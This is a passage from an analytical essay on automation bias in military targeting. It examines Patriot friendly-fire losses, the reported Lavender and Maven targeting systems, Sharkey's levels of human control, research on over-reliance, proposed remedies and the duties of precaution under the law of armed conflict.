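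Over-trust explains the first incident better than the second. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the system's classification. The tactical director in the second incident accidentally removed a safeguard against wrong classifications, either not knowing or forgetting which mode the batteries were in. Airline pilots make the same kind of mode error, and a more sceptical director could have made it too.

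Neither Hawley nor the Board's published summary states how many seconds were available for a veto. Hawley says that ballistic-missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to take part in directly, although an operator can still abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the crews' task as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley interpreted the panic as the crew's scramble to regain awareness, which is the most dangerous form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

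The Board also found causes unrelated to the crews' psychology. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". According to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army already knew from exercises that identification was poor. The briefing recommended operating the batteries manually. The Board admitted that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had failed.

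The rarity of real targets helps to explain why a trusted system could do so much harm. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had to engage only nine enemy missiles, probably destroying all of them. The two friendly aircraft therefore made up two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. The US Army Research Laboratory records that this rate led the Army to request a study of human performance. Only about one sortie in 20,000 ended in such a loss, but real targets were so few that these rare errors made up a large share of the engagements, as in the example of the 1,000 radar tracks.

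### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they treated its output much like a human decision, although they believed it was wrong in about one case in ten. They often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. Aircraft then bombed many of the people whose names the officers had approved. The 20-second figure is for Lavender and does not cover the time officers spent on Gospel's buildings.

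At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 eight-hour days for twenty officers. Officers therefore didn't have to decide in 20 seconds just because the list was long. If they worked that fast, the reason may have been pressure from commanders for more targets, trust in the software or a belief that checking was pointless.

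The 206 hours is an illustration that assumes officers reviewed every name and took 20 seconds on average, and nobody has shown either. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, attributes the 20-second figure to reports and says that many approvals took "as little as 20 seconds", which describes the fastest ones.

What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that a target is male will reveal an error if the software has marked a woman, but not if it has marked the wrong man, however long the officer spends on the check.

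The Israeli military disputes this account. It has denied using AI to identify people as militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says analysts must examine targets independently and only a commander can decide to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

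If that is right, the important human decision came before any officer saw a name. A commander who accepts less certain identifications gets a longer list with more mistakes in it, even if every reviewer follows the rules carefully. Automation bias would then be the wrong explanation, and training reviewers to resist it would do little. But Kahn and colleagues make this point in a footnote based on one newspaper's reporting, which isn't enough to refute the officers Abraham interviewed. Both accounts could also be true of different units or weeks. No public inquiry has produced the system's logs, which might settle the matter. It is well established that Israeli forces used software to help find targets, but not that officers routinely approved its suggestions without thinking.

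### Maven and the war with Iran, 2026

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American armed forces, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify and process targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They also say Maven cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100. The staff numbers differ by the same factor, so the saving may be in labour rather than elapsed time. Neither figure shows how many targets were correct.

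The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's total averages out to about one target every 86 seconds. Staff can work in parallel and had probably prepared many of the strikes before the war, so each decision may have taken longer than that, but a commander could not have examined every target personally.

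One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The American military said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Iranian Revolutionary Guard base.

It is still uncertain what Maven showed the planners. Bloomberg reported in September that it had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Three people told CNN, however, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Information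 that was years out of date apparently led the planners to believe the site was military, and the force fired Tomahawk missiles at it.

A preliminary American assessment found the United States at fault, and Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it (Egypt Independent, 2026). The Associated Press (2026) found that by early July the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress later that month.

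Officials have given conflicting accounts of AI's role. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that they had examined whether AI was to blame and thought human error more likely. They said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. People involved in the unreleased review later told Bloomberg that the causes included over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the Bloomberg report, but its headline makes one of several alleged causes sound like the official verdict.

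| Claim about Minab | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | A preliminary US assessment, supported by public evidence | Well supported, though not formally admitted |
| American forces used Maven in the campaign | Consistent reporting and statements by officials | Well supported |
| The intelligence was out of date | Unnamed officials speaking to more than one news organisation | Likely |
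| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's reporting | Alleged |
| Officials ignored the platform's warnings | Three unnamed sources speaking to CNN | Alleged |
| Over-reliance on AI contributed | People involved in an unreleased review | Alleged, and in tension with what officials said in March |

The allegations about the recommendation and the warnings could both be true, because the same platform may have proposed the site and warned that the information about it was old. If so, staff who accepted the proposal and ignored the warning trusted the platform's recommendation too much and its warning too little. Haste would explain that better than any fixed attitude to AI, because accepting a proposed target and skipping re-verification both save time.

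Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with what is known about the Minab strike, but it can't establish what caused it. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't answer the witnesses' concern, because the person who approved the strike may not have known how old the intelligence was. Whether that person knew would also matter in any criminal case. A UN mission has already reported grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

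Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely did what their programmers intended, and that people may have been unable to keep up. Fogarty said much the same of Aegis in 1988. Neither judgement covers whether the designers should have expected people to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A system that does this can overwhelm the people who are supposed to check its output.

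### Why one accident rarely has one cognitive cause

In all four cases, the people who authorised force relied largely on a conclusion by someone or something else that the target was an F-14, an incoming missile, a militant or a military site. Better evidence was sometimes within reach. The airliner's altitude was on a console in front of the air-warfare officer, and if CNN's sources are right, the warnings about Minab were in the software the staff were using. The armed forces' earlier choices about displays, training, launch modes and the number of targets had also determined how much checking was likely, and those choices are easier to document than anyone's state of mind.

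An officer who approves a wrong target may trust the software, trust the colleague who passed it on, fear a commander's displeasure or be too tired to care, and these causes can look the same from outside. Asking the officer afterwards may not help, because sincere memories can be wrong. The Vincennes operators who remembered 7,800 feet seem to have been sincere, and one said he hadn't been able to get the number out of his mind. Only the ship's recordings showed that the memory was wrong.

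Even when investigators know what someone believed, they have to judge what would have happened if that person hadn't believed it. Crist and Crowe had the same report and disagreed about whether the mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending made a difference. When a silent, unidentified aircraft approaches during a battle, several beliefs may each be enough to make a captain fire, so correcting one of them might not change the decision.

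Accidents are also a biased sample of decisions. The crews who shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18 used the same system, and had much the same training, as those who stopped nine Iraqi missiles. The crews seem to have trusted the system too much if one studies only the two losses, but not if one studies only the nine missiles. Hawley's 1992 warning holds up well partly because it didn't depend on any single accident. It drew on research about many kinds of automation, and he claims only that such research can predict the kinds of error people will make, not when or how often.

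## What a person needs in order to supervise a weapon

If research can predict the kinds of error operators make, it should also help specify what they need to avoid them. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who adapted the levels of automation to weapons, tried to derive those needs from the psychology of reasoning. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016), a chapter in the volume edited by Bhuta and others, argues for combining the best of human and computer abilities instead of letting programs control weapons. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018), a short paper for the Geneva talks, sets out the argument step by step.

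### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey, following Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, divides reasoning into two kinds. People use fast, automatic reasoning for routine or well-practised tasks, such as riding a bicycle, and slow, deliberate reasoning for problems that need thought, such as a diplomatic decision. Automatic reasoning starts first. People can override it by deliberating, but deliberation takes attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it.

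In Sharkey's view, automatic reasoning has four weaknesses that make it unsafe for judging targets. People who rely on it suppress doubt, so if an ambiguous object looks like a legitimate target, they feel certain that it is one. They invent causes and intentions. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may immediately take the people for fighters loading rifles. They favour confirmation, so they are likely to accept a target that a computer suggests. They also don't consider what evidence might be missing. A man firing a rifle may seem hostile to an observer who hasn't looked around and seen the wolf hunting the man's goats.

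### Five levels of human control

Sharkey's scale ranks arrangements by how much the person does:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
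| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey worries that even at level 2, where people choose from a ranked list of targets, they will accept the top one unless they have enough time and attention. He rejects level 3, where people approve a single recommendation, because it encourages automation bias. His evidence is an experiment by Mary Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, people at level 3 were significantly less accurate than those at level 2.

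At level 4, an attack no longer needs approval and goes ahead unless someone objects within a time limit. Sharkey argues that this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He gives the Patriot losses in Iraq as an example of what happens when people have to veto quickly, but they fit level 4 only partly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents, which fits level 3. The director who ordered the launchers to ready before the loss of the F/A-18 had not meant to fire at all.

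A month after rejecting level 3, Sharkey co-wrote a report for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation that accepted it, recommending that German forces keep to levels 1 to 3 (Amoroso, Sauer, Sharkey and colleagues, 2018). Both papers cite the same Tomahawk experiment. The level alone may matter less than either paper implies. An officer at level 3 who approves one target a day and can open the original images may deliberate more than an officer at level 2 who picks from a list of fifty in ten minutes.

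Sharkey's conditions for meaningful human control are more informative. A commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area when starting an attack, be able to notice and react to changes, be actively engaged mentally, have time to deliberate, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Taken literally, "full" awareness would rule out the F-16 strike that Ekelhof described, because the pilot could not see the compound through the cloud. The German report drops the word "full" and acknowledges that level 1 is difficult to achieve in many circumstances. The conditions also describe one person, although a team may share knowledge of a target.

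### When slower thinking helps

Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of reasoning. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that the features said to define each kind often don't occur together. A practised driver, for instance, brakes quickly and effortlessly, but on purpose.

Fast judgement can also be good. Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied firefighters' quick decisions, concluded in 2009 that experts' intuitions can be trusted if their environment is regular enough to learn from and they have had feedback on their judgements. A radar operator who has practised against thousands of realistic simulated missiles may meet both conditions, but a targeting officer who never finds out which of the targeted buildings were homes lacks the necessary feedback.

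Thinking for longer does not always make people more independent of a machine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to defer more often to AI advice that was wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision and accept the AI's. They may have used the extra time to persuade themselves that their first decision was wrong.

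*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to Sharkey's worry about haste. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They worked under a time limit on half the images. About 7 per cent of the time, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

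Researchers often measure such influence as the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If an officer expects a strike to kill ten civilians, the software predicts two and the officer settles on six, *w* is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the officer ignored the software, and 1 means that the officer adopted its figure. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI had almost as much influence as the experts' own first estimates, and more when they were short of time.

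Sharkey's case against hurried approval therefore requires only that people rely more on a machine's suggestion when they have little time or evidence of their own, whether or not there are two kinds of reasoning. But extra time mainly helps people who have independent information to check.

### Sixty seconds

In missile defence, there may be almost no time for any kind of reasoning. Imagine that a ship's radar detects a missile 60 km away, flying straight towards the ship at 1 km per second. The missile will arrive in 60 seconds. The other figures in this budget are invented, since real systems differ:

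| Use of time | Seconds | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from 60 km | | 60 |
| Tracking and classifying the missile | 12 | 48 |
| Telling the officer, then passing the order to the launcher | 8 | 40 |
| Interceptor's flight to a point 10 km from the ship, at 1 km per second | 10 | 30 |
| Safety margin, because the missile must not come closer than 10 km | 10 | 20 |

The officer has 20 seconds for judgement. That may be enough to check the track's altitude and ask whether a friendly aircraft is due, but not to study the surroundings. If four missiles arrive together and the officer judges them one by one, each gets five seconds. If the missile flies low and the radar first detects it at 30 km, the crew is ten seconds short even with no time set aside for judgement.

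A crew that wants the option of a second shot has even less time. It must launch the second interceptor by second 40. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first one hit, the first interception must happen by second 35, when the missile is 25 km away. The first interceptor takes 25 seconds to fly that far, so the crew must launch it by second 10, before the radar has finished tracking the missile.

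As early as 2014, Sharkey and Brehm noted in *Losing control of our humanity* that missile defences finish their work within seconds, leaving operators little control beyond switching them on and off. The German report exempts such defences from its ban on level 5, on strict conditions. They may fire only at munitions, only when nobody has time to intervene, and only if their design makes it nearly impossible to use them against other targets. Operators must also watch them constantly and be able to shut them down quickly.

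A Patriot in automatic mode would not meet these conditions, because it can also attack crewed aircraft. A defence that tracks a mortar shell can calculate where it came from, but the conditions would also forbid an army from programming another weapon to fire back at once. The attackers may have set up the mortar in a residential street and fired it by remote control, so the German report calls for a commander to assess the site first.

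Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology goes further than this exception, arguing that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. If so, any human judgement has to come earlier, in deciding whether and where to use the weapon.

### What supervision depends on

Supervision can fail even when there is time for it. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of discussions among researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work.

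A weakness in any one of these limits the value of the others. Suppose the screen shows signs of 80 per cent of the software's errors, the officer recognises 80 per cent of those, and has time to stop the attack in 80 per cent of the cases recognised. The officer then stops only 51 per cent of the errors. Training that raises recognition to 95 per cent increases the total to 61 per cent, because it changes neither what the screen shows nor the time available.

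Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita sort the causes of automation bias into three tiers: the user, the technical design and the organisation. These tiers also help show which part of the problem each remedy can address.

### The user

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend setting standards for what users must understand before they operate a system, and they use Tesla's driver-assistance software as their example. In 2016, weeks before the first fatal American crash involving the software, Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested it and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails or calls. McNeill presumably knew more about the system's limits than most owners did, so the example also suggests that knowledge alone is not enough.

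The evidence for training is limited. Training reduced one kind of error in Skitka's flight simulation but not the other, and the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues didn't test it directly. Among Rosbach's pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so an officer's confidence is a poor sign that training has worked.

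Practicing without the machine, as Bainbridge recommended, may be more useful than lessons about it. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe how the US Naval Academy dropped its requirement to learn navigation by the stars and later restored it. Sailors can fall back on the skill if an enemy jams satellite navigation, and it also helps them notice when the electronic system is wrong. Image analysts could similarly spend some days finding vehicles without software. Their unit would process fewer images on those days, which is a real drawback in wartime.

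Training can also make people too distrustful of automation. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures to make people aware of automation bias could produce a systematic bias against AI. A crew that has learned only to distrust its console may dismiss a warning of a real missile.

### The design

Many designers propose showing how confident the software is, which can help. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved people's performance but did not significantly raise their trust. Other results are weaker. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and that its effect varied substantially with the quality of the explanation. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to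 improve joint decisions.

A confidence score is also useful only if it is accurate. About nine in ten of the answers that software scores at 90 per cent should be correct, but the scores from modern neural networks are often inaccurate. Developers can adjust the scores using past cases, but an enemy can make them inaccurate again by introducing a new decoy.

Showing sources lets an officer check the evidence instead of the machine's interpretation of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link to the original photograph, with its date beside it, is therefore likely to be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. But sources can reassure people who never open them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that clickable sources themselves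 influence how much people trust an AI.

More information can also make supervision harder. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a study in which users who could see each step of a language model's work became more critical but also more overloaded, and did not get better results. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, received so many alerts that they had great difficulty recognising that the aircraft had stalled, even though one of them was a stall warning.

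French and Lindsay propose software that generates options and points out overlooked facts but does not choose an action. They discuss Haditha, Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005. The marines failed to notice that a car was riding too high on its wheels to be full of explosives, which software might have pointed out. This design would avoid the single recommendation that Sharkey objects to, but the software would still influence officers, because they rarely consider options it leaves out.

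Designers can instead require people to commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts automatic acceptance. Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures can work better than explanations but that users like them less, so a busy staff might look for ways around them. But in an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, three such measures did not reduce bias, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

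Whether operators should see an AI's advice before or after forming their own judgement depends on how much time they have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice first. A military could reasonably require operators to form an independent judgement first for a planned strike on a building, but not when responding to an incoming missile.

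A milder measure is to add a click or a disclaimer at critical points, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists among ways to reduce reliance. It probably works less well once people click without reading. In Skitka's experiment, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect.

### The organisation

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the US Army uses Patriot and how the US Navy uses Aegis, both of which can identify and attack threats automatically. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and Army training emphasised rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and its manuals warned that parts of the system might fail. Both forces still shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and there were too few accidents to tell which policy is safer. But the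 comparison shows that a commander can change how people supervise a weapon without buying a new one.

A commander can insert test cases. Airport screeners face a problem much like that of target reviewers, because real bombs are so rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets appear in 2 per cent of cases than when they appear in half. Many airports therefore project fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how this makes threats less rare, gives screeners frequent feedback and measures how many threats they catch. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests whether such insertions also help people find real targets that look different from the inserted ones.

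A targeting staff could mix deliberately wrong recommendations into its queue and count how many an officer catches. If the officer caught 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 74 per cent. This estimate is imprecise, but it is far better evidence of supervision than a signature on a form. Someone could attack a fictional target by mistake, so the system would have to remove each one before it could reach a weapon. The test would also cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to insert, and it should not be used in the 20 seconds before a missile interception.

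Limits on the number of decisions per hour have a precedent in medicine. American rules forbid laboratory staff to screen more than 100 cervical smear slides in eight hours, or 12.5 an hour, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. At that rate, ten officers could review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. Judging a target may well take longer than judging a slide, but the figure suggests that a force with enough staff could run a large campaign under such a limit.

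Working faster can increase the number of errors by more than it increases the error rate. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that radiologists who double their reading rate increase their risk of missing something by 25 per cent. If the same were true of an officer who misses 8 in every 100 bad targets, the officer would miss 10 in every 100 at double speed. The officer would also see twice as many, so 20 would get through in the time that 8 did before.

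Not all the evidence favours simple limits on workload. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* reports that reading mammograms in uninterrupted batches has reduced the number of women called back without reducing the number of cancers found, though long sessions may cause fatigue. Protecting officers from interruptions could therefore matter as much as capping their workload. Armed forces might also ask for an exemption like the one for American laboratories, which can generally exceed the limit for slides that a computer has already screened. A similar exemption for target lists would remove the limit where automation bias is most likely.

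### Judging earlier

The remaining remedy is to make judgements earlier, when people have time to deliberate. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force has fielded a system. It calls for certification before the government awards a contract, so that officials can review where the system is reliable and how it is likely to fail. In the example above, that would be the time to improve the screen and the means of stopping an attack, neither of which training can change. Kahn similarly puts more faith in testing, doctrine and training than in placing a human in front of each machine.

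People can make some judgements before an operation and set them down as rules. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the weapon's task determine which of Sharkey's levels the law would require. For the ship in the time budget, such a rule might allow automatic fire for the next 30 minutes, in open sea, at objects approaching from the north at more than 700 metres per second. A person would have to approve any other shot. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, so the rule would exclude it from automatic fire even if nobody recognised it within 20 seconds.

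The rule would not protect the ship automatically against a slow cruise missile. It could also fail if interference created a false missile track, as happened before the Patriot crew shot down the F/A-18. The officers who wrote the rule could not foresee everything that might enter the area, so someone would still have to watch for changes and be able to suspend it.

Judging targets early is riskier on land, because the facts have more time to change. The planners of the Minab strike apparently relied on information years out of date. A force that approves targets in advance therefore needs an expiry date for each approval, after which its software will not send the target to a weapon until someone has rechecked the evidence.

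## What the law asks of the person who decides

An officer who approves a wrong target on a machine's advice may have broken the law of armed conflict, committed a crime, or done neither. The law of armed conflict mostly concerns conduct, such as whether the attackers took as much care as circumstances allowed. Criminal law also concerns what the attackers knew and intended. Automation bias matters to both, because an officer who relies too much on a machine may take too little care while believing that the target is lawful.

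### Checking the target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify a target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers this duty likely to be part of customary law, in which case it would also bind states outside the protocol, such as the United States.

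The people who plan or decide on an attack are not always those who release the weapon. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, reports an Italian air force general's view that when pilots bomb preprogrammed coordinates, the duty to get the target right lies with their chain of command and the officer who approved the mission. If software produced the target, that officer can't pass the duty on to the software.

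"Feasible" means practicable, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Wolf takes this to mean that a check is compulsory if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage. Suppose a slower method would halve the number of wrong targets that software proposes. If 20 in every 100 proposals are wrong, the slower method removes ten wrong targets per 100 proposals. If one in 100 is wrong, it removes one per 200. The same delay might be compulsory in the first case and optional in the second. A force that has never measured its software's error rate can't make this comparison, so Wolf puts measuring it first among the possible precautions for choosing how software classifies people.

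Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, not just the final approval. Planners might study a factory carefully but then order the attack from an altitude at which the pilot can't tell it from civilian factories nearby. With software like Lavender, as the press described it, one of the earlier stages is choosing the score above which a person becomes a target. Suppose 99 per cent of people who match every feature the software looks for are militants, but only half of all militants match every feature. Lowering the required score will target more militants but also more civilians, so whoever sets it is making a decision about precautions.

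Article 50 also requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally have a civilian use, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives an example of how hard the assessment can be. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection from attack for as long as they are taking part in hostilities, but one who steals them to sell keeps it, even though a camera might record the same movements in both cases.

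Automation can make an officer feel certain when there are still grounds for doubt. An officer who sees a score of 92 per cent beside a name may have no doubt that the person is a combatant, although eight in every 100 people with that score would be civilians even if the scores were accurate. If the rule depended on what the officer felt, automation bias would be an excuse. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a more objective test in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

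Haste is a weak excuse for skipping precautions if the attackers chose to hurry. The ICRC maintains that using an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping a feasible precaution, including one that another weapon would have allowed. A commander who has one munition that can be recalled after launch and one that can't may therefore have to use the first. The ICRC's paper doesn't cover decision support, but the same reasoning would apply to a staff that approves fifty targets a day when it could have checked ten properly.

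Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that such software is a harmless aid. They explain how armed forces apply the duty of precaution during targeting and examine Israel's reported use of decision support since October 2023. They conclude that these systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also consider how cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight, and urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons. Their case study depends on reports that Israel partly disputes, but their legal concern depends less on those reports, because Article 57 applies to whoever decides on an attack, whether the software selects targets or only recommends them.

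It is often unclear which safeguards the law already requires. *The Interpretation and Application of International Humanitarian Law*, a background paper by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), surveys the public views of states and experts on autonomous weapons. All agreed that the law of armed conflict applies, but not on how. They often proposed measures to protect civilians without specifying whether those measures came from a legal rule. This affects liability, because an officer who skips a second check has broken the law only if the check was a legal duty, not just good practice. UNIDIR has since published *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), a set of realistic scenarios to help states work through such questions.

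### Estimating harm in advance

Proportionality depends on what attackers should have expected, not on how many people died. In Galić's case, the tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test is usually called the reasonable commander standard.

Suppose software predicts that a strike will kill two civilians, and it kills twelve. The strike may still have been lawful if the commander had good reason to rely on the prediction. But if the screen showed that the prediction was for an attack at night, and the commander attacked an office building at noon, relying on it was not a reasonable use of the information.

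HCSS (2025), a policy note from a Dutch security institute, warns that decision support could reduce proportionality to arithmetic. Software can estimate deaths, but the commander has to compare them with a military advantage that has no unit of measurement. The commander may give the estimate more attention than it deserves because it is a precise figure.

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must make the comparison without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit. The ICRC argues that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since people can make legal assessments only before that point. Someone who launches a Harpy over a valley would therefore have to consider every radar it might find, including one beside a hospital, and any changes they could reasonably foresee. If several strikes are meant to disable one air-defence network, the commander may consider that wider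 aim when judging each strike's advantage, but otherwise each strike has to be proportionate by itself.

The standard could weaken as armed forces get used to automation. If every staff accepts the software's estimates unchecked, a court might come to accept that as reasonable conduct for a commander, though it wouldn't have to. In 1932 an American appeals court found the owners of two tugboats at fault for not carrying working radios, over which the crews would have received storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a civil case about lost barges, but the reasoning could apply equally to a targeting staff.

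### Whether the law requires situation awareness

Suchman argues that programmers can't turn Protocol I's definition of civilians into a list of features to detect, because it defines them negatively, as people who are not combatants. Soldiers can follow the rule of distinction because they interpret it in each situation, but the designers of a machine must specify unambiguously the conditions under which it acts.

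Suchman also relies on a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, when the United States was planning a missile shield. Tests can show that software meets its specification, but they can't show that the specification will suit a real war, especially when an enemy is working to defeat its assumptions. Suchman concludes that weapons that select human targets without human judgement violate the law and that states should prohibit them. Suchman excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an incoming uncrewed device from this argument.

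Some military lawyers reply that the law governs results and reasonable care, not inner states. An inattentive soldier who fires at a tank and hits it has not attacked a civilian. They argue that a commander may likewise use a weapon that reliably hits lawful targets, even if nothing in it resembles awareness.

This reply works better for some targets than for others. The ICRC compares a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine with one that detects utility trucks of a kind soldiers have taken over. The first is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but the second may strike civilians fleeing in the same kind of truck. A commander could know enough about a stretch of sea to use the first weapon lawfully, but it would be much harder to know enough about a road to use the second.

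No rule makes awareness a duty in itself, as the reply rightly says, but taking reasonable care usually requires someone to notice reasons for doubt. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so someone must be in a position to notice that. Suchman's 2016 claim that engineers had made no progress towards situational awareness now seems outdated, because AI has become much better at interpreting images and instructions in context. Parnas's point still holds, since good test results don't show how software will perform against an enemy who has studied it.

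### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

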